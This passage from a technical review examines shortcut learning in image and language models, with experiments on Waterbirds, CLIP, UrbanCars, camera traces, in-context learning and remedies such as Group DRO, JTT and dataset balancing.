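Retraining the last layer shows that a network has learned a feature, but not which data it learned the feature from. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds, and reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. When they trained the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the new last layer, this rose to 92.9%. Most of the relevant features therefore came from ImageNet, and they advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. Training on the dataset itself improved the features more clearly for CelebA and for collections of satellite images and chest X-rays.

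Kirichenko and colleagues have better evidence from networks that started from random weights. They stacked one small image above another. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, served as the shortcut, while the bottom image was harder to recognise and always determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training example, the networks had 0% accuracy in the worst group. Yet a new last layer could still classify the bottom image with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, though not if it was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of examples, retraining the last layer worked for all three kinds of image.

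This agrees with the XOR model, in which the strength of the shortcut also determined whether the network learned the signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that retraining the last layer assumes the network has learned both features. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that shortcuts damaged several parts of a network, so we should not expect a new last layer to repair everything. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried to get an ImageNet network to classify objects by shape instead of texture, retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on images without the usual textures raised it to 81%.

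Low worst-group accuracy does not always mean that a network relies on a shortcut. In another of their experiments, they trained a network on birds against a plain grey background, so it could not learn to link backgrounds with labels. It still scored only 75.2% in the worst group on the ordinary Waterbirds test pictures, about the same as the 73.8% of a network trained on the usual pictures. A network trained on pictures in which background and label were unrelated scored 91.9%. Busy scenery can cause errors in a network that was trained without any.

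### Architecture as a restriction

Expressivity can also mean which functions a model can compute. A convolutional network that averages over positions cannot use location to tell stars from moons, however many filters it has. This design rules out location but still lets the network use other features. Making a network smaller is a cruder restriction, because it limits both memorisation and the network's ability to learn the intended rule. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, small models had better worst-group accuracy than large ones but worse average accuracy.

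Changing a model's architecture may not stop it from using a shortcut. Ghosal and colleagues reported that vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, resist shortcuts better than convolutional networks, but Izmailov and colleagues found no such difference. In the worst group of Waterbirds, their transformer reached 89.3% accuracy, and a convolutional network with similarly extensive pretraining reached 88.9%. Both kinds of network can easily extract the background, which is the shortcut in this dataset.

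*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports a much larger effect from changing the training objective. A generative classifier learns how probable an input is given each class, $p(x \mid y)$, and chooses the class that makes the input most probable. It has to model the whole picture, so it still has something to learn about the bird after it has learned the background. This should protect it from gradient starvation.

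Li and colleagues trained all models from random weights and chose their settings without using group labels. The ordinary image classifiers were ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers:

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary classifier | Worst group, generative classifier | Average, ordinary classifier | Average, generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
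| CelebA | 50.5% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The generative image classifiers were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They differed from the ResNets in design as well as training objective. They must be expressive enough to model entire photographs, yet they relied on the shortcut less than the ResNets did, so expressivity alone evidently does not lead a model to the shortcut.

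The prediction that more expressive models use more shortcuts therefore fails for standard training, at least when expressivity means depth or width. It holds for reweighted training on unbalanced data. In that case, the harmful paths are details unique to single pictures, which let a model fit the exceptions while still relying on the shortcut. This supports the idea that additional paths can pull a measure away from its goal, but it is not evidence that larger models find more spurious cues.

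The experiments on size could easily have missed such cues. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds measures only how much a network relies on the background. If a larger network also used the lighting, or the edges left by pasting the birds onto new scenes, the score might not change. Testing the prediction properly would require training networks of several sizes on data with many known spurious cues, then breaking the link between each cue and the label separately.

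## Do large pretrained models still take shortcuts?

Developers often start from a large model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or on a large text collection, then fine-tune it or use it unchanged. Such models are a hard test of the path-multiplicity condition because their size and their training data should have opposite effects on shortcut use. A larger model can compute more paths to the label, which should increase shortcut use, but it usually also learns from more varied data, which should decouple some of those paths from the label.

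The example with weak cues shows how one effect can hide the other. Suppose that a small model can extract the bird's shape and five spurious cues, and a large model the shape and eleven. Varied data leave only one of the small model's cues and three of the large model's correlated with the label. When the remaining cues become uninformative, accuracy falls by:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
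| Uniform data | 19.9 points | 29.3 points |
| Varied data | 0.0 points | 13.0 points |

The larger model has a greater loss on both sets of data. But the loss falls from 19.9 points for the small model trained on uniform data to 13.0 for the large one trained on varied data, so someone who compares only these two may credit the model's size for the improvement. Separating the effects of size and data requires testing all four combinations. The two sets of data should have the same number of examples and differ only in how the cues relate to the labels.

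### Classifying pictures with captions

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is the best-known method for pretraining on captioned pictures. OpenAI trained the original CLIP models on 400 million pictures paired with text from the web. A CLIP model has an image encoder $\phi_I$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder $\phi_T$, which does the same for a sentence. Training makes each picture's embedding more similar to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions.

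The model can then classify pictures without training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a gull", and the model picks the class whose caption best matches the picture $x$:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

During pretraining, the proxy is agreement with captions rather than with class labels. People who post a picture of a polar bear may well mention the snow, so snow helps the model match the picture with its caption. Snow becomes a spurious feature only when someone uses the model to name animals.

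OpenAI's CLIP was an early example of a large pretrained model that takes shortcuts. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that it recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset when the background was water, but 70.1% when it was land. CLIP wasn't trained on that dataset, so it must have learned to associate birds with backgrounds elsewhere. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that when CLIP had to distinguish spiders from crabs, it correctly identified only 42% of the spiders on beaches, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

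Captions also allow shortcuts that class labels do not. *From What to How* (2025) describes over 220 failures of CLIP models on ImageNet classes. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and others from writing in the image. CLIP models were less affected by spurious visual features than linear classifiers were, but much more affected by ambiguous words and writing.

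### Five explanations for CLIP's robustness

The original CLIP models attracted attention because their accuracy fell unusually little when the test data changed. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points of accuracy, while CLIP models lost about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five explanations: the amount of training data, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the contrastive loss.

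More accurate networks usually do better on changed data too, so Fang and colleagues measured effective robustness,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy on the changed data. The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the changed data that one would expect from an ordinary ImageNet network with the same $\text{acc}_1$.

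They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures to test the role of language. A CLIP model trained on these pictures and texts was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same pictures with class labels. They also pretrained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without captions, then taught it ImageNet's classes by searching the captions for class names. This network's effective robustness was close to that of a CLIP model trained on the full captions.

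Neither the wording of the test captions nor the choice of contrastive loss explained CLIP's robustness. Earlier work had ruled out the amount of training data by showing that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The remaining explanation was the training distribution. Fang and colleagues call this distribution "more diverse", but they did not measure how much the relation between cues and captions varied in it.

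Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) then compared CLIP models trained on six sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, in *Quality Not Quantity*. Shutterstock was best for recognising sketches and Reddit for objects in unusual positions and places, but no source was best on every test. Combining two sources did not produce a model with the strengths of both. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from each source had effective robustness about midway between those of the models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone, and it was still about midway when trained on all 30 million pairs. Adding sources therefore does not guarantee robustness, as hospitals' merged X-rays also showed.

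These tests change many things at once. A sketch of a dog lacks the usual background, colour and texture, so a model can fail on it without relying on any one shortcut.

### Polar bears on grass

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested backgrounds more directly. They collected animal photographs from the website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and had one CLIP model classify the photographs. For each kind of animal, they kept the backgrounds on which the model did best and worst, provided that the gap in accuracy exceeded 5 percentage points. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow, for example, but 70.9% of those on grass.

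This selection exaggerates the gap for the model used to make it, whose accuracy was 30.2 points lower on the harder backgrounds. Two other CLIP models trained on the same data had gaps of 20.9 and 17.6 points, so the gap is not limited to that model. The table below gives results for some of the others, which can also be used to calculate the ratio of each model's errors on the harder backgrounds to its errors on the easier ones. LAION-2B is a large, loosely filtered collection of captioned pictures, while DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are more strictly filtered.

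| Image encoder | Training data | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 points | 2.1 |
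| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, class labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points | 1.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data reduce reliance on backgrounds, while more data alone does not. They report the same for effective robustness. However, the largest model trained on LAION-2B made about half as many errors as the smallest on both kinds of background, so the gap in percentage points shrank but the ratio of errors, shown in the last column, did not.

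Networks trained on ImageNet also had smaller gaps than comparable CLIP models. This does not show that CLIP models rely on backgrounds more in general, because a CLIP model's failures determined which photographs went into the dataset. Older tests could favour CLIP for the same reason. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of pictures that an ImageNet network had misclassified.

The harder photographs may also be hard for reasons other than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that spurious backgrounds alone cannot explain the accuracy gaps. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) similarly objects that accuracy alone does not show whether a model used the background or the animal.

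### Larger models trained on the same data

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) come closer to separating the effects of model size and data in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public image-text models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters on ImageNet, the hair-colour task from CelebA, and UrbanCars, a dataset in which the model must tell city cars from country cars. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow.

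The 194 models include 11 sets whose members differ only in the size of the image encoder. The correlations in the table compare the models' ranks, so a value of 1 would mean that more parameters or more data always went with higher accuracy.

| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
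| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger encoder, same data | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
| Comparisons in which the larger encoder did better / worse | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

With the data held fixed, larger encoders did better on ImageNet but not in the worst groups. The average loss of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that size does harm, because the results varied widely. In one set of four encoders, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest. Zero-shot accuracy in a single group also depends on how the captions divide the classes. A model that tends to predict "truck" whatever the picture shows will do badly on city cars even if it ignores the background.

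The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the object matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

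They also credit careful selection of training data with a gain of up to 25 points on UrbanCars. That figure comes from comparing models trained on two datasets of about two billion pairs. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.7% with the curated dataset and 54.1% with the unfiltered one, but the models also differed in design. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%, although the DataComp-1B models were 23 points better on ImageNet. More data may also help even when it is no more varied, as the earlier results on Waterbirds showed.

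### Traces of the camera

To experiment on data diversity itself, researchers need a cue they can measure in millions of pictures. The camera is one such cue, because many image files record the camera and its settings. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 pretrained image encoders retain this information. They kept the encoders fixed and trained a linear classifier to predict the camera from the embeddings.

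The photographs came from Flickr, and no photographer appeared in both the training and the test set. The researchers masked the central 95% of each picture to keep its subject from revealing the camera. Every encoder trained on captions identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers. Encoders trained on class labels or on pictures alone mostly retained less of this information. Traces of image processing were much stronger. Some caption-trained encoders were more than 80% accurate at identifying which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had undergone.

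These traces change predictions when the camera or compression is correlated with the picture's subject. Ramos and colleagues classified pictures by their nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Compressing all the examples differently from the test picture had little effect on accuracy. But accuracy fell, considerably in some encoders, when examples from the wrong classes shared the test picture's compression and examples from the right class did not.

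To test the effect of camera type, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same thing. Some encoders were almost always right when the incorrect options came from a different type of camera than the query, but accuracy could fall below 85% when they came from the same type.

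Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, looked for the cause in the training data. In a sample of about 40 million web pictures with camera records, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. Traces of these camera settings in a picture therefore help to predict its caption.

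To test this explanation, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how many of its pictures received that setting instead of a random one. When class and setting were not linked, the trained network's embeddings revealed almost nothing about compression. As the link grew stronger, the network did better on test pictures with the same link and worse on ordinary ones, as expected if it was using a shortcut. Its embeddings also revealed more about resizing and the camera's manufacturer, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. The network seems to have learned to detect fine-grained traces in general, so its sensitivity to compression, resizing and camera may largely have a single cause.

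The researchers then trained models with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million web pictures. The sets differed in how strongly camera settings were associated with topics (0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1). The type of camera interfered most with recognition in models trained on the set with the strongest association, and usually least in those trained on the set with the weakest. This experiment compares the two rows of the table at the start of this section while holding the model and the number of pictures fixed. The comparison is imperfect because selecting pictures to change the association also changed the mix of topics.

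Training methods also affect how strong the traces are. Encoders trained on pictures alone usually learn from copies with altered colours and added blur, and these changes destroy many of the traces. When Stojnić and colleagues made such changes in ordinary ImageNet training, the traces became much weaker. Accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%, although training on greyscale pictures may help with sketches for other reasons.

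### Fine-tuned language models

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned two text models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MultiNLI. Both models date from before 2020 and have nearly the same design. They differ more in pretraining than in size, since RoBERTa was pretrained for longer and on more text.

The researchers had a language model write short programs, each of which checked sentence pairs for a surface pattern that might give away the label. They kept ten patterns that reliably went with one label, such as a negation in the hypothesis. Another language model then edited sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. If the edits clearly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, the researchers counted the pattern as one the classifier used.

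BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its presence multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten. This may be because the combination is less available, since a model has to look at both sentences to detect it. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit.

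More pretraining did not help on every task:

| Model | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa | 74.5% | 55.7% |

HANS tests whether a model relies on the word-overlap rules, while the spurious cue in CivilComments is a mention of a social group. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining stops models from relying on the overlap rules but not from associating identity with toxicity. One possible reason is that models learn a great deal from general text about who did what to whom, which makes the core feature in HANS easier to extract. The same text may also contain the link between certain groups and abuse.

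### Learning from examples in a prompt

Large language models can also classify text without fine-tuning, through in-context learning. The user puts a few labeled examples and a new input in the prompt, and the model predicts the new input's label. The model's parameters do not change, so it is not trained to match these particular labels. Any preference for shortcuts must come from earlier training or from how the model processes the examples.

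*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews both the shortcuts a model already has and those that come from the examples in its prompt. Models are already biased towards certain label words, often common ones, and may choose an answer option because it is first or last. They also tend to repeat labels that appear near the end of the prompt. As for shortcuts from the examples, models may treat shared wording as a sign of entailment in language inference, and in question answering they may pick an answer near words that also occur in the question.

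Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in prompts to measure their effect. Each prompt contained four examples, and those with one of the two labels included a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test inputs with the other label, so a model that followed it would get them wrong. Adding triggers only to the prompt examples changed accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most a few points in nearly every case.

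For the OPT models, which Meta released in 2022, the trigger sentence reduced accuracy by:

| Parameters | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (MR) | Product reviews (CR) | Offensive posts (OLID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 21.8 points | 17.5 points | 49.8 points | 29.2 points |
| 2.7 billion | 27.4 points | 17.4 points | 58.6 points | 20.2 points |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 points | 20.1 points | 49.2 points | 25.1 points |
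| 13 billion | 33.7 points | 31.2 points | 34.6 points | 32.2 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The largest model lost the most accuracy on three of the four datasets, but it lost the least on product reviews, and the three smaller models show no consistent trend. When the trigger was a single word, the largest model again lost the most on three of the four datasets. The researchers also tested two sizes of GPT-2, an older model, and the larger one lost much more accuracy than the smaller one. However, the smaller one scored only about 50% without any trigger, so it had hardly learned the task from the examples.

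Song and colleagues cite three studies in which larger language models were no better at avoiding shortcuts and five in which they were more prone to them. They explain this with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt. Such a model will also pick up accidental links. Four examples with a trigger fit a rule based on the trigger as well as they fit the intended rule, and often only the label words, such as "positive" and "negative", indicate which one the user meant.

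## What happens when one path is closed?

If many paths lead to the label, the network should move to another when developers close one. This is the fourth prediction drawn earlier from John and colleagues' account. Existing remedies for shortcut learning provide a test, because most target one path and leave the others open.

### What the usual remedies need to know

Group DRO trains the network on whichever group it currently serves worst. It solves

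$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. On Waterbirds, a network that goes by the background has a high loss on waterbirds over land, so training concentrates on those pictures until the loss falls. Memorisation can defeat this, as it can defeat reweighting, because a network that fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a stronger penalty on the weights or stopped training early, and gained 10 to 40 points of worst-group accuracy on a language inference task and two image tasks. Group DRO requires someone to name the spurious feature and label it in every training example.

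*Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced JTT, a method that needs no such labels for training. Developers first train a network by ERM for a short time and collect the examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network, giving those examples more weight. If the first network relied on the background, its mistakes are mostly images of birds in unusual places.

JTT's developers may still use group labels in a small validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train the first network. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that JTT with such labels reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds, and ERM 72.6%. But *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports only 32.9% for JTT and 32.2% for ERM when developers choose settings without group labels. Those networks also started from random weights, so the missing labels may not be the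 only reason JTT gained so little over ERM.

Targeted augmentation edits the suspected cue in the training pictures, for example by swapping backgrounds between classes. It doesn't need labels for individual pictures, but developers have to know what kind of cue to look for and how to change it.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

A dataset with only one known spurious feature cannot show whether a remedy for that feature makes the network rely on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, therefore built UrbanCars with two spurious features, the background and a second object. The dataset contains city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, and country cars, which are trucks and vans. They pasted each car onto a street or country scene and put the second object to its right.

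In the training set, the background matches the car 95% of the time and so does the object, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures ($0.95^2$) and neither does in 0.25%. The researchers calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. For a ResNet-50 trained by ERM, this average was 97.6%. They then measured how far accuracy fell below it in three kinds of picture:

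| Background | Object | Share of training pictures | ERM accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% | 82.3% | 15.3 points |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% | 86.4% | 11.2 points |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% | 28.4% | 69.2 points |

Worst-group accuracy would normally describe only the last row, where both cues mislead. The other two rows show what happens when only one does. The last gap is much larger than the first two combined, probably because conflicting cues roughly cancel out, so the prediction depends on the car. When the cues agree, they are right in 99.7% of training pictures, which encourages the network to rely on them over the car.

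The next table shows how the gaps changed under different remedies. CutMix is a general augmentation method that pastes part of one picture into another. Subsampling discards pictures until all groups are the same size. A negative gap means accuracy was above average.

| Method | Training labels for | Average accuracy | Gap, unusual background | Gap, unusual object | Gap, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
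| ERM | neither cue | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | neither cue | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Targeted augmentation (CF+F) | neither cue | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | neither cue | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | neither cue | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
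| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both cues | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | both cues | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

When group DRO or subsampling used labels for only one cue, the gap for that cue shrank and the gap for the other grew. Retraining only the last layer had the same effect, but weaker. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

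JTT's results depended on when the first network stopped training. After one pass through the data, ERM's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%, where chance would give 50%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. So a first network stopped after one pass mostly finds pictures with unusual backgrounds, and a second pass makes it better at finding those with unusual objects. The two cues are equally predictive, so the order in which the network learns them must depend on something else, such as how easy they are to extract.

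### More reliance or a missing counterweight?

The gap can grow even if the network gives the remaining cue the same weight as before. When the background is usual and the object unusual, a network that uses both cues is often right because the background counters the object. If the network stops using the background, only the car itself counters the object, so accuracy on these pictures falls.

A rough calculation can separate these effects. Suppose that the evidence from the car varies between pictures with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, and that the background and the object add or subtract fixed amounts $B$ and $O$. The accuracy for each kind of picture is then

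$$\Phi(m \pm B \pm O)$$

with a plus for each cue that matches the car and a minus for each that does not. Fitting this to the results gives:

| Method | Evidence from the car, $m$ | Weight on background, $B$ | Weight on object, $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Subsampling, background labels | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
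| Subsampling, object labels | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.04 |

The fitted accuracies are within about three points of the measured ones. Discouraging the use of the background barely changed the weight on the object, so the object gap grew mostly because the background no longer offset the object's influence. Discouraging the use of the object increased the weight on the background, especially with subsampling. But subsampling with labels for one cue also discards 90% of the pictures, which makes the car harder to learn.

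UrbanCars is therefore weaker evidence for the fourth prediction than it appears from the gaps. The network shifted noticeably to another cue in only one of the four cases, and that cue was the one it learns first. This fits the view that a network takes the easiest path. Every method that used labels for one cue also did better than ERM when both cues were misleading.

### The watermark on the cartons

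Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had added deliberately. Many ImageNet training pictures in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle that names a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes.

To test for the shortcut, the researchers added a transparent watermark to every validation picture, creating ImageNet-W. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", but the choice of word didn't matter because networks responded to such writing whatever it said. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across 19 models, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average, and the largest pretrained models lost 3 to 5 points.

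These losses overstate the effect of the shortcut. The watermark raised the average probability that the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" by only 7.6 points, so most of its new errors cannot have been "carton". Writing across the middle of a picture also obscures the subject. Better evidence for the shortcut is that the watermark made networks better at recognising real cartons, by 40 points for the ResNet-50 and by 12 to 16 points for CLIP models used without further training. Some of those CLIP models were trained on LAION, a web collection that contains cartons with similar watermarks.

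The researchers then tried to remove ImageNet shortcuts one at a time by retraining the last layer on altered pictures. Repainting the pictures in other styles reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark's effect on carton accuracy rose from 30 to 36 points. They suggest that repainting can make the watermark stand out more. The validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the six-point rise amounts to three pictures. Most of the other increases on ImageNet were below 10%, so the ImageNet results are weaker evidence of displacement than the UrbanCars results.

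Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, closes several paths together. It trains a separate last layer for unaltered pictures and for each kind of alteration, such as new backgrounds or added watermarks. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, average accuracy was 96.7%, and the gaps fell to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. On ImageNet, the loss from watermarks fell from 25.4 to 6.2 points with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Averaging the layers' predictions without weighting them left a loss of 17.8 points. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but developers must know every kind of shortcut in advance and be able to simulate its absence.

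### Adding a weak shortcut

An experiment that added shortcuts complicates this account. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on four versions of nine ImageNet classes: the object alone, the object with its background, the object with a watermark, and the object with both. They varied the watermarks' font, size and position. The test images had random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

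Networks trained with background shortcuts did worst, and those trained with watermarks did fairly well. Networks trained with both came in between, even when the researchers added a second watermark. Adding the weaker shortcut, the watermark, had apparently reduced reliance on the background. This may be because learning one shortcut leaves less error to drive learning of the other, as in gradient starvation. But watermarks also cover part of the picture, which might make the background harder to use.

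The result contradicts the simplest version of the first prediction, that more paths always mean more harm from shortcuts. It also suggests that developers who remove a weak shortcut may push a network towards a stronger one. Zhao and colleagues' remedy penalises confident mistakes and hides random positions from the network's attention, so that the network cannot rely on one fixed region. Developers can use it without knowing which shortcuts are weak and which are strong.

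### Balancing a dataset until nothing is left

Developers of text datasets often try to close paths by adding or removing examples until no simple feature predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this cannot remove every shortcut without also removing what a model should learn. Their example is a training set of four short reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so the set meets the strict standard set out in *Competency Problems*. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good".

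Balancing pairs of features as well as single features stops a model from using those pairs as shortcuts, but it can also remove what the model should learn. In the XOR function, for example, only the pair of inputs predicts the label, so balancing pairs leaves nothing to learn. If the longest text in a dataset has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ words removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and keep enough of the useful ones.

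Some dataset builders use a model to find and remove easy examples. A stronger model can then find subtler patterns in what remains, which leads the builders to filter more aggressively. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense built this way, the best early model scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. These scores alone do not show whether the later models found new shortcuts or understood the texts better.

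The paper also argues that a model needs some of these correlations. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. A dataset with equally many unhappy recipients would teach a model not to make that assumption. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve results on new data, but they would rather give models more examples of negation and sarcasm and let them decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model a sentence saying only that a film had, to the writer's great surprise, been different from what the writer expected. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, and "great" and "surprise" were among the words that most influenced its answer.

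Balancing several cues by discarding data is also expensive. If $k$ independent cues each match the label 95% of the time, cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves a fraction

$$2^k \times 0.05^k = 0.1^k$$

of the data. That is 10% for one cue, 1% for two and 0.1% for three. The loss of data probably explains why subsampling with labels for both cues reduced average accuracy on UrbanCars to 71.1%. Compton and colleagues found something similar with chest X-rays. Making a disease equally common at two hospitals helped more consistently when they compared training sets of the same size.

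### When many cues help

Spurious features can also make a classifier more reliable if they fail at different times. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, explain this with camels, cows and dogs. In the training pictures, camels stand on sand and have brown fur, cows stand on grass and have dotted fur, and dogs are indoors and black. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, while another uses its shape and fur. Given a brown dog on grass, they produce these scores:

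| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model that uses fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Two models can both misclassify a picture of an animal while their average classifies it correctly, because each model picks a different wrong animal. Lin and colleagues noticed such corrections in WiSE-FT, a method that averages the parameters of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. On five altered versions of the ImageNet test, mean accuracy was 58.1% before fine-tuning, 53.8% after it and 63.0% for the averaged model.

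Their theory uses three classes and features of equal strength. On new data, each spurious feature loses its link to the label with probability $p$ and then points to a class at random. Suppose two models each use two core features and three spurious ones, and share none of them. If $p = 1$ and ties are broken at random, each model alone is wrong 18.5% of the time, while the two combined are wrong 4.8% of the time. The paper gives 11.1% for a single model, which leaves out the cases where all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class.

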